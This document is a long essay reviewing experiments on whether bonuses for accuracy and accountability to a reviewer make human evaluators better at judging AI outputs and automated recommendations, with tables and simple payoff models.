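The exception was a pair of trick questions. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but most people first think it costs 10, which would make the bat cost 110 on its own. People who doubt their first answer can find the right one with simple arithmetic, but they may have no idea what to do if they doubt their first answer to the cancer problem.

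Enke and colleagues interpret the pattern in much the same way, arguing that higher stakes make people rely less on intuition, but that many problems also require a way of thinking that people don't have. We can call mistakes that come from relying on intuition errors of effort, and mistakes that come from lacking the required way of thinking errors of ability. In the inequality, q is high for errors of effort and close to zero for errors of ability, so a bonus can reduce only errors of effort.

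The students had only their own reasoning to work with. Evaluators who can search the web can more easily use extra time to find evidence, so Enke and colleagues' results may be too pessimistic for them. But the Gemini raters could search, and their bonus made little difference overall.

Payments have worked better for judgements of political headlines. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) paid Americans for correctly judging whether headlines were true. Across four experiments with 3,364 participants, the payments improved accuracy and reduced partisan bias by about 30%. The payments taught people nothing about the news, so many of their mistakes must have come from a lack of motivation. The results are less encouraging for evaluators, because most of the improvement came from people accepting true headlines that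 favoured the other party, while the main worry about evaluators is that they accept false outputs.

An organisation could find out which sort of error its evaluators make by offering some of them a generous payment for each correct judgement on a trial batch with known answers. If they slow down but their d′ (the measure of discrimination introduced earlier) stays the same, the money would be better spent on training or better access to evidence.

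### Paying for good questions

Some bonuses reward how people work, whether or not their judgements are right. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Few lay people could answer them unaided. Participants made a first guess, questioned the language model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers had asked it directly.

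Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by adopting its original answers.

Half of the participants knew that they might earn a £6 bonus, about a third of their basic £18.16. The bonus did not depend on their answers. The researchers would give GPT-3.5 each person's conversations as examples to imitate, test it on 72 similar questions, and pay the bonus if its accuracy rose by at least 10 percentage points. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on participants' accuracy or on how far they moved towards the model's answer. Nobody earned it, though one person's unusually long conversations came close, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%.

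A participant could not improve her chance of winning the £6 bonus by getting her own answers right, so the bonus added nothing to b, and the result is not evidence against paying for accuracy. At most, it suggests that offering to pay people for asking good questions doesn't make them better judges, especially if they have to guess what a good question is.

The study also had half of the participants, some from each bonus group, read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. These participants moved less towards the model's original answer, and in an exploratory analysis they were right more often when that answer was wrong. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but Recchia and colleagues' planned analysis found no significant benefit. These participants also gave less accurate probabilities for their answers. The arguments seem to have made people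 warier of the model without making them reliably better at judging it.

The transcripts give a rough idea of q's size when evaluators lack expertise. The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants ended up right in 72 of them. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer. Six people learned nothing useful from the model, and another six had misrecorded their answers, broken the rules or known the answer already. The other 40 caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by approaching the question from several directions.

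Questioning exposed about a fifth of the errors and took about seven minutes per question. If a correct judgement earns $1, the chance of error is 25% and q is 0.2, a check is worth 5 cents. At $12 an hour, seven minutes cost $1.40, so the reward would have to be $28 per question for checking to break even.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, changed people's behaviour much more, by paying them extra for not taking the AI's answer. They start from a model in which a person can accept the AI's recommendation or solve the problem herself. If she only wants to maximise her expected gain, she accepts when

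P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

P_AI and P_H are the probabilities that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of her effort, γ is the reward for a correct decision and β is the penalty for a wrong one. This is the earlier inequality in another form. The sum γ + β corresponds to b, because it is what she gains by being right instead of wrong, and P_H − P_AI corresponds to p × q, because it is how much her effort raises the chance of a correct decision.

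Suppose an evaluator would be right 80% of the time on her own and the AI is right 75% of the time. She should still accept the AI's answer if she would give up more than 5% of what is at stake to avoid the effort of working it out herself. An evaluator who understands the odds perfectly can therefore over-rely on an AI because the pay doesn't make up for the effort.

Holstein and colleagues' remedy is a bonus, θ, for correct answers that people reach independently. With it, she accepts when

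P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) / (γ + β)

If θ equals λ / P_H, the bonus exactly compensates the evaluator for her effort, and she accepts only when the AI is at least as likely to be right as she is.

In a test of this idea, 180 online participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph appeared beside the AI's label and a rough indication of the AI's confidence. Participants could accept the label or move to another screen and choose one themselves. Each participant worked under one of three pay schemes, all with a maximum payout of £1.80.

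| | Flat reward | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accepting a correct label | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Pay for choosing a correct label oneself | 6p | 6p | 9p if the AI was unsure, otherwise 3p |
| Labels accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

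Paying the bonus on every image clearly rewarded people too much for choosing to solve the problem themselves. Someone with a 50% chance of being right could expect 3p from choosing her own label and only 2.7p from accepting the label of an AI that was right 90% of the time. She could earn even more by choosing to solve the problem and then entering the AI's label, which doubled her pay for the same answer. Holstein and colleagues put the rate of this behaviour at 45% with a bonus on every image and 32% with the targeted bonus. The rate was 17% under the flat reward, where it earned nothing extra, so some of these people had probably reached the same answer as the AI on their own. But several participants said they did it for the money.

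The targeted bonus had better results. On images where people tended to do better than the AI, they accepted fewer of its labels (13% instead of 22%), and their accuracy rose by about 7.5 points. They also completed fewer images, 23.6 on average instead of 25.4, and reported a heavier mental load.

These gains in accuracy are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The overall gain of one point is a standardised difference of only 0.09. With two groups of 60 people, a difference that small would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, and significance requires about 2. The paper reports 5.04, probably because of how it weighted participants' results. By the same calculation, even the gain of 7.5 points would not be significant. The overall drop in reliance is large enough that it would be significant on any reasonable test.

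The scheme rewards independent work on items where such work is likely to help. The nearest equivalent for evaluators of AI outputs would be extra pay for correct judgements on outputs that an automated rater judges with low confidence. This would suit a system like the one in the Gemini study, where the AI rater's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. It would not help evaluators catch errors that the automated rater misses with high confidence, and might even draw attention away from those errors.

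### How pay moves the acceptance threshold

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, having to correct the AI's errors influenced workers more than the prize did. Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. These workers missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for workers' characteristics. The extra step seems to have made workers more willing to accept figures without making them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones.

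Many review processes probably create similar extra work for evaluators who reject an output, since people naturally ask for an explanation of a rejection but not of an approval. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the outputs and another correct the ones it flags. Asking for a short explanation of every verdict would also remove the imbalance, but would cost more.

Pay can move the threshold deliberately. Suppose an evaluator earns a for each right output she accepts, r for each wrong output she rejects, and nothing for a mistake. To earn the most, she should reject an output when the probability that it is wrong exceeds

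a / (a + r)

If catching an error and accepting a correct output pay the same, the threshold for rejecting is a 50% chance of error. If catching an error pays three times as much, it is 25%. An organisation that considers a missed error three times as harmful as a needless rejection could use the second pay scheme to give its evaluators a reason to be as suspicious as it wants. This could work even for errors of ability, because it only requires evaluators to act on doubts they already have. But if the organisation pays only for caught errors, a is zero and evaluators will earn the most by rejecting everything.

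### When the answer key is wrong

All these schemes require someone to know the right answer. Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers, reviewed some of the verdicts by hand, and thought them very accurate. Most organisations can't afford that for more than a small sample of outputs, so they may be tempted to pay evaluators for agreeing with one another instead.

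Paying evaluators to match the majority works tolerably well if they make independent mistakes, because the majority will then usually be right. But their mistakes are not independent when they all read the same convincing output. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators can overstate the quality of their work when the same AI suggestions have influenced all of them. If only three evaluators in ten notice a subtle error, those three lose money for being right, and they learn to ask themselves what other people will accept. Similarly, Rathje and colleagues found that paying people to identify headlines their political allies would like made them less accurate at judging whether the headlines were true.

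Thinking about other people's answers can sometimes improve accuracy. Holstein and colleagues cite a study by Shaw and others in which crowd workers judged more accurately when they were paid and asked to consider their peers' responses than when they were only paid. However, those workers may not have faced text that misled everyone in the same way.

A flawed answer key does similar damage. In the earlier batch of 100 outputs with 20 errors, the five most convincing errors might also have fooled the people who wrote the key. An evaluator who judges every output correctly would then score 95, while one who catches only the 15 easier errors would score 100. A prize for the top scorers would go to the less accurate evaluator.

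An employer can get a reliable key by planting errors, as Beck and colleagues did. It takes outputs that it knows to be correct, alters some of them and pays evaluators according to how they judge the altered and unaltered outputs. Planted errors also keep p from falling as the AI improves. If 5 outputs in 100 are wrong, adding 19 with planted errors raises the share of wrong outputs to about a fifth. With the rewards used earlier, a check is then worth 10 cents again instead of 2.5, provided that evaluators know roughly how many errors to expect and can't tell which outputs are planted. But they spend about a sixth of their time on outputs that nobody needed them to judge.

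The planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter. Swapping two digits is easy, and the workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught most errors of that kind without a bonus. Errors that follow from a plausible misreading of the rules take much more skill to write, and most workers missed them. An employer who plants only the easy kind will pay evaluators to look for mistakes they would have caught anyway.

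## Accountability to a reviewer

A bonus for accuracy only works if someone knows the right answers. Asking evaluators to explain their judgements to a reviewer doesn't require an answer key, so accountability is easier to set up and can cover unsettled questions. But it gives evaluators a reason to make judgements that are easy to defend, which aren't always accurate.

Accountability works through the expectation of being evaluated, so the evaluation itself need not take place, as Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) point out in *An accountability account*. An organisation could therefore hold evaluators accountable for every judgement while reviewing only a few, as long as evaluators can't tell which ones will be reviewed.

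### Three ways to prepare for a reviewer

According to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people's response to accountability depends on whether they know their audience's view and whether they have already taken a position. People who know the audience's view and have not taken a position move towards that view because it is the easy option. People who don't know the audience's view can't do this, so they try to anticipate a critic's objections, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism". People who have already taken a position spend most of their effort justifying it, which he calls "defensive bolstering".

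Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested these predictions on 325 people, who gave their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. The researchers promised some of them anonymity. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of these knew their partner was liberal, some knew their partner was conservative, and the rest knew nothing about their partner's views. About half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policy, and the others did so afterwards.

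Coders scored the thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who saw capital punishment purely as barbaric would score 1. Someone torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person would score 3, and higher scores required connecting such considerations to each other. The attitude scale also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers indicating more liberal attitudes.

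| Partner's views | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, thoughts written after rating | Attitude, thoughts written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partner (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People who wrote their thoughts before rating the policies and knew nothing about their partner thought in the most complex way. Those who knew their partner's politics shifted their views towards their partner's. Among people who had already rated the policies, those who were accountable wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts than the anonymous group, though the difference was only marginal for those with a conservative partner.

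People moved towards their partner's views only if they had written down their thoughts first. This surprised the researchers, because Tetlock had expected conforming to be an effortless shortcut. Instead, people seem to have reasoned their way to their partner's position. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, the people primed to get along also thought hard and ended up agreeing with their partner.

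The order of steps in an evaluator's work is easy to change. If a form asks for her verdict and then her reasons, she is in the same position as the people who committed themselves first. Asking for the considerations on both sides before the verdict might make her more self-critical, but if she knows what the reviewer wants to hear, it might also give her time to persuade herself of it. The experiment can't show whether either order would make her more accurate, because the policy questions had no right answers.

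Commitment is a particular problem when a reviewer questions an output the evaluator has already approved. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which people managing a failing policy were most likely to commit more resources to it when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

### When accountability makes people more careful

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the existing experiments and described when they expected people to think self-critically. People should learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and they should not know the reviewer's views. They should also believe that the reviewer is reasonably well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

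Tetlock's three responses explain the conditions on timing and unknown views. The other conditions concern what will satisfy the reviewer. An evaluator can satisfy a badly informed reviewer with a superficial explanation, and she may see no reason to take an illegitimate reviewer seriously. If the reviewer cares about something other than accuracy, the evaluator will try to supply that instead.

An organisation can meet most of these conditions by choosing competent reviewers and explaining their role before work starts. It is harder to keep the reviewers' views unknown to evaluators, who see which judgements a reviewer overturns and can probably predict the next correction after a few weeks. Rotating reviewers would delay this, but reviewers who all follow the same house style would still become predictable.

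### First impressions of a murder case

The best-known demonstration of accountability's benefits is an experiment Tetlock published in 1983. Students acted as jurors and read evidence for and against the guilt of a Mr Grey, a murder suspect. They all read the same evidence but in different orders, which should not have affected their verdicts.

Students who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first, a bias called a primacy effect. Students who were told beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict did not show this bias, and they remembered more of the evidence. Telling students only after they had read the evidence did not help. Accountability therefore seems to have changed how students took in the evidence, which is why they have to know about it before they start reading.

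The absence of an order effect shows that accountable students were more consistent, but nobody could check whether their verdicts were right. Better evidence about accuracy comes from a 1987 study by Tetlock and Kim, in which people predicted how others had answered a personality test. Accountable people predicted more accurately and had more realistic confidence in their predictions.

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) adapted the murder case for professionals in the Netherlands. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about a chief executive whose organisation had gone bankrupt. Nine suggested that he had mismanaged it and nine that he had not. Participants could not take notes or go back. They then estimated how likely it was that he had mismanaged the organisation and explained their estimate from memory.

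Accountability had no effect on the first two groups, of 86 students and 77 regulatory professionals, because many had overlooked the notice that someone would assess their judgements. For a third group, of 85 judges and other legal professionals, the researchers made accountability harder to miss. Accountable participants expected to explain their judgements face to face to peers and professors at the same workshop. They took longer, recalled more arguments correctly (p = 0.008) and made fewer factual errors (p = 0.027), but they were no more likely to weigh the arguments against each other instead of listing them.

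A sentence in the instructions saying that a reviewer may check the work could therefore fail because nobody reads it, as can happen with an accuracy prompt. The gains in memory may also matter less to an evaluator who can reread the output. She would benefit more from checking additional claims or searching for better evidence, but this experiment allowed neither.

### Five decades of experiments

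The broadest survey of this research is *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska and colleagues, 2019). They screened 6,559 records and summarised 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on how people make decisions and behave. The most frequent was that accountable people took longer to decide. Accountability also protected people against many biases but made some others worse.

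People who take longer to decide are trying harder, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. The Gemini raters also slowed down when Jain and colleagues offered them a bonus, but their overall accuracy improved little. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists both good and bad effects of accountability. In some studies, it made people's confidence more realistic and led them to take evidence against their hypotheses more seriously. In others, it made them keep investing because of what they had already spent, avoid risk and ambiguity, or accept plausible but wrong reasoning. The last effect is especially worrying for evaluators, who have to reject wrong answers that come with plausible reasons.

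The experiments are also better evidence about students than about people at work. Aleksovska and colleagues found that 83% of the experiments took place in the laboratory and 73% used mostly student samples. Effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals.

*A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) covered 3,266 managers at one company, who rated 17,149 employees. The researchers found no evidence that accountability narrowed the gap between the ratings of White and racial-minority employees, and they doubt that inattentive managers or too small a sample explains this. The gap in ratings doesn't directly measure accuracy, so managers might have judged better in ways the main outcome didn't capture. But rating employees is a routine task done for an employer, so it is closer to an evaluator's work than a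 single laboratory session is.

### Answering for the process or the result

A reviewer can hold evaluators accountable for how they reached a judgement (process accountability) or only for whether it proved right (outcome accountability). Most researchers have preferred process accountability because they worry that people who answer only for results become anxious and defensive, and have no guidance on how to do better. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in an experiment on judging other people's attitudes, compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. Later researchers cite their work as evidence that outcome accountability can make people's thinking less complex. They also cite it as evidence that accountability can improve calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right.

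Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) challenged this preference with a much longer experiment in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. In a ten-month tournament, 1,850 people forecast political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All took the same 90-minute training course, which covered methods like looking up how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both equally.

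Half of the process groups' score came from habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources. Independent forecasters determined the other half by rating how useful the written justifications were and how well they applied the training.

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened, with 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A forecaster who gave 75% to an event that then happened would score

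(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The table gives the score for each group's average forecast. To make the scores easier to interpret, the last column shows the probability someone would have to assign to the correct answer on every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

| Accountable for | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
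| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Nothing (separate group) | 0.411 | 55% |

The last row exaggerates the benefit of accountability. The unaccountable forecasters came from a separate pool with looser entry requirements, and they received neither training nor feedback. Training probably explains little of the gap, because a group that was accountable for accuracy but had no training scored 0.269. Feedback could explain much more, since people have little chance to improve if they never learn how they are doing.

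The comparison between process and outcome accountability is fairer, but feedback complicates it too. People accountable for accuracy received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions was settled, about three times a month. Those accountable for process could see what had happened but received their accuracy scores only at the end of the season. The advantage of outcome accountability grew over the season, as one would expect if the scores helped people learn. For individual forecasters, the advantage was small, at 0.018 on the Brier scale, and it disappeared under another measure of accuracy.

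So the tournament doesn't show that outcome accountability is better for evaluators in general. Forecasters could be scored once the outcomes were known, but scoring evaluators requires paying experts to determine the right answers. Without a reliable answer key, outcome accountability would have the same problem as paying for accuracy.

In the tournament, process accountability helped people share what they knew, even though their own forecasts were less accurate. When other forecasters read the written justifications, they changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time if the writer was accountable for process, and 8.2% of the time if the writer was accountable for accuracy. Across all groups, 85% of these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group the writer was in.

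The forecasters who wrote the most convincing justifications were not the most accurate group. Evaluators who practise justifying themselves may likewise improve their explanations more than their judgements, which could mislead a reviewer who judges them by their explanations.

Managers have to watch for gaming under either system. Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at the food company Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, shifted the timing of shipments and payments to produce steady growth. Evaluators who answer for their accuracy could similarly choose easy outputs to evaluate. Process rules can become rituals that impress superiors without improving anyone's judgement.

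Holding evaluators accountable for both process and accuracy seems most practical. A reviewer could ask them to follow standards like the US intelligence agencies' ones that Tetlock and Mellers quote, such as describing how reliable their sources are, expressing uncertainty and separating evidence from assumptions. The organisation could also score evaluators on a sample of outputs with known answers. In the tournament, individual forecasters who answered for both process and accuracy did about as well as those who answered only for accuracy, and their justifications were nearly as persuasive as the process group's.

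### Reading too much into the details

Accountable people pay attention to more of the information in front of them, which is a disadvantage when much of it is irrelevant. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) showed this in *Accountability* with the dilution effect, in which people give a useful fact less weight when they receive irrelevant facts alongside it.

They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some learned nothing else about him. Others also read that he was cheerful, played tennis a few times a month or had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these details useless for predicting grades. Two other groups received additional relevant facts, such as whether Robert found his courses interesting. Half of the participants expected an interviewer to ask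 them afterwards how they had used the information.

The researchers told participants to predict an average grade of 3.0 if they had no useful information. The table shows how far their predictions were from 3.0.

| Information about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.575 | 0.62 |
| Hours and irrelevant details | 0.315 | 0.11 |
| Hours and relevant facts that agreed with them | 0.67 | 0.78 |
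| Hours and relevant facts that contradicted them | 0.175 | 0.075 |

The irrelevant details reduced the influence of Robert's study hours by about 45% among unaccountable people and by about 82% among accountable people. The same participants also judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, and the reductions there were 38% and 82%.

When all the facts pointed the same way, accountable people made more extreme predictions than unaccountable people, so they were not just playing safe. Their written thoughts suggest that they were trying too hard to find meaning in everything. One thought Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another thought that playing sports showed he had a lot of energy, which would help his grades. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountability made people use more information without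 making them better at telling which of it was useful.

Each figure in the table comes from only 20 people, and the evidence that accountability increased dilution is moderate (p is about 0.02 for Robert and 0.04 for the patient). Tetlock and Boettger also point out that participants may have been reasonable to use the details. In ordinary conversation, people expect others to tell them only what is relevant, so participants could have assumed that the details the researchers gave them were relevant.

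No experiment described here tested dilution on AI outputs, but dilution could plausibly affect evaluators of long, detailed answers. Suppose a chatbot's explanation of algal blooms names the wrong nutrients but also includes four accurate paragraphs on water temperature, fish and the history of a lake. An evaluator who would have rejected the wrong sentence on its own might give the error less weight among so much correct detail. If she expects to justify her verdict, she may look for significance in the other paragraphs and conclude that such a thorough answer is probably reliable.

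Dilution would then push the evaluator towards accepting the answer. In the experiment, irrelevant details moved people back towards the prediction they would have made with no useful information. An evaluator who knows that the model is usually right would, without other information, assume that its answer is correct. Expecting details to be relevant could also mislead her more than it misled the students, since a chatbot can add any amount of accurate but irrelevant detail.

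If this inference is right, a reviewer should ask evaluators to justify their verdict on each claim separately instead of on the answer as a whole. The Gemini raters, who judged one sentence at a time, already worked roughly this way. People who compare two long answers for RLHF usually have to form an overall impression, so accountability might harm their judgments more.

### Pleasing one's own department

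Most of these experiments used an audience that participants had never met, but people at work usually know their audience well. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied the effect of knowing the audience in an experiment with professional staff at several advertising agencies. The staff first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements. They then received research data on the advertisements and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Some expected to have to justify their predictions.

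Accountability made research and account staff, whose supervisors tend to favour quantitative analysis, give the data more weight. It made creative staff, whose supervisors tend to value empathy and personal judgement, give the data less weight. Each group relied more on the kind of reasoning its own superiors would accept. But the data were equally informative to both groups, so accountability must have led at least one of them to use the evidence less well.

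When the research was a poor guide to consumers' reactions, accountable agency staff relied more on their own judgement. They seem to have noticed that the data were weak, unlike the students in the dilution experiment who read about Robert's tennis. Experience may therefore protect professionals from some of the dilution effect, at least when the evidence is of a familiar kind.

Accountability also made the agency staff more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate, but it made Tetlock and Boettger's students less confident. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an evaluator who expects to be questioned has good reason for the confidence she expresses.

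Evaluators of AI outputs also have constituencies. A software engineer and a lawyer who judge the same answer may each rely on the kind of evidence their own profession respects. If the reviewer belongs to the team that built the model, evaluators may guess that the team wants them to approve the model's outputs. Making them justify their verdicts to that team could then lead them to approve more wrong answers and give better explanations for doing so. A reviewer from outside the team, whose pay and reputation don't depend on the model's success, would give them less reason to approve wrong answers.

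## Accountability when checking a machine's output

In most of the experiments on accountability, people had only the evidence and their own judgement. Many evaluators also see an automated recommendation, such as another model's verdict on the output. Expecting a reviewer's questions could make them check that recommendation more carefully. It could also make them follow it, because they can then blame the system if the judgement turns out to be wrong.

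### Omission and commission

People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. Suppose an AI assistant highlights doubtful sentences in a chatbot's answer. An evaluator makes an error of omission if she overlooks a false sentence because the assistant left it unmarked, and an error of commission if she rejects a true sentence because the assistant highlighted it.

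Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured how often people make each kind of error. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to stay on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or they passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

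The aid gave no instruction at six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. At six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. So doubts about a machine don't always lead people to check it, especially if they have something else to do.

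Students still did better with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Someone who ignored the aid completely would have avoided most of the errors it caused, but would have handled about 11 fewer of the other 88 events correctly. A defence that only made people distrust the aid could therefore reduce automation bias but lower their overall accuracy.

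### What people have to answer for

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, used simulated flights to test whether accountability reduces these errors. Students made fewer errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, but not if they were accountable for other aspects of the task. This makes sense if the parts of the task compete for attention. A student who expects questions about how closely she followed the target has a good reason to watch the target and leave the gauges to the aid.

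This result supports holding evaluators accountable for whether their verdicts are right, not just for how many outputs they check. Accountability for quantity alone might even make them rely on the AI more.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that errors of omission and commission both fell in the experiment and that overall performance improved. This suggests that accountable students became better at telling good instructions from bad ones, since students who just distrusted the aid would probably have done worse overall. But if the gauges were as reliable as in the earlier experiment, students could catch any mistake by glancing at them, and few evaluators have such a quick and reliable way to check an AI's verdict.

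Accountability also seemed to help in a combat simulation. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified targets with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

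This result is encouraging, but each group had only about 13 students, and it is unclear how accountability helped. The aid was wrong 40% of the time, so students could have done better by relying on it less, without getting better at spotting its mistakes. The result supports holding people accountable when they work with a poor aid, but it is weaker evidence for doing so with an AI that is right 95% of the time.

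### Pilots who felt accountable

In a parallel experiment with professional pilots, however, making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Yet Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it, and made fewer errors, than pilots who didn't. Students showed the same pattern.

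The researchers did not randomly decide which pilots would feel accountable, so other differences between the pilots could explain the result. Conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to check her instruments and to feel answerable for her work. A pilot who has just checked everything may also be more inclined to say that she felt accountable. In either case, making a careless pilot feel more accountable might not change how she flies.

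Professional pilots may also have felt accountable already. If so, the experimenters' instructions added little, which would fit Aleksovska and colleagues' finding that accountability affects professionals less than students. Such instructions could also add little for experienced evaluators who know that their employer tracks their work.

When the pilots explained their decisions, they sometimes "remembered" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An evaluator who explains her verdict an hour later could also describe evidence she never found, without meaning to deceive anyone. A reviewer would do better to ask for the sources the evaluator saved while checking than for her recollection of what convinced her.

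### Telling people that they are responsible

The simplest form of accountability is a notice telling people that the decision is theirs. *Check the box!*, the hiring study mentioned earlier, tested such a notice on 93 people, most of them psychology students. For each of two jobs, they chose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening individual applicants' pages.

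One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
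|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right applicants chosen (of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen (of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The notice about responsibility did not significantly increase checking or improve people's choices. The warning led people to open significantly more detail pages for the first job and spend more time on the applicants' personality interviews for the second, but it did not significantly improve their choices either.

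Everyone had to choose exactly five applicants, so being more suspicious of all of them could not raise a participant's score. The score therefore measures how well participants told the right applicants from the wrong ones, and neither instruction clearly improved it. However, participants in every group already chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a gain of around 0.4 applicants from the notice on the first job.

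People who received the notice agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.5 on a five-point scale, against 2.6 in the group with basic instructions), but the computer's records show no significant increase in their checking. This is another reason to doubt that the pilots' feeling of accountability made them careful.

A stronger version of the notice might have worked. The notice said people would be asked about their reasoning, but not who would ask them or what would depend on their answers. The paper also points out that people in experiments already expect to be evaluated, so the other groups may have felt accountable too. The result does count against the common practice of adding a line to the instructions that says the human is responsible for the final decision.

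People who received the warning rated their own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions (4.3 against 3.7 on the same scale), although they had not chosen significantly better applicants. The extra checking had apparently made them more confident.

Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), where people classified tissue samples with advice from a biased AI and then continued without it. Warned participants were less likely to carry the AI's mistakes into their later judgements. But the main measure covered only the kind of sample that the AI had got wrong, so it can't distinguish between participants getting better at telling samples apart and simply becoming more suspicious.

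### Few direct tests

Few experiments have led people to expect that they will have to justify how they use an AI's advice. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability with automation, the flight and combat experiments described above, and ran a third. Forty people played a simulation in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the others believed nobody was collecting data.

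León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) later published the experiment in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*. People who expected an interview shared more, which changed both their own scores and the partner's, but the combined score did not change significantly. So expecting an interview can affect how people treat an automated partner even if no authority figure is present. Since the players didn't have to judge whether the partner was right, the experiment can't show whether accountability helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The two groups also differed in more than accountability, because people who think nobody is recording the game may not take it seriously.

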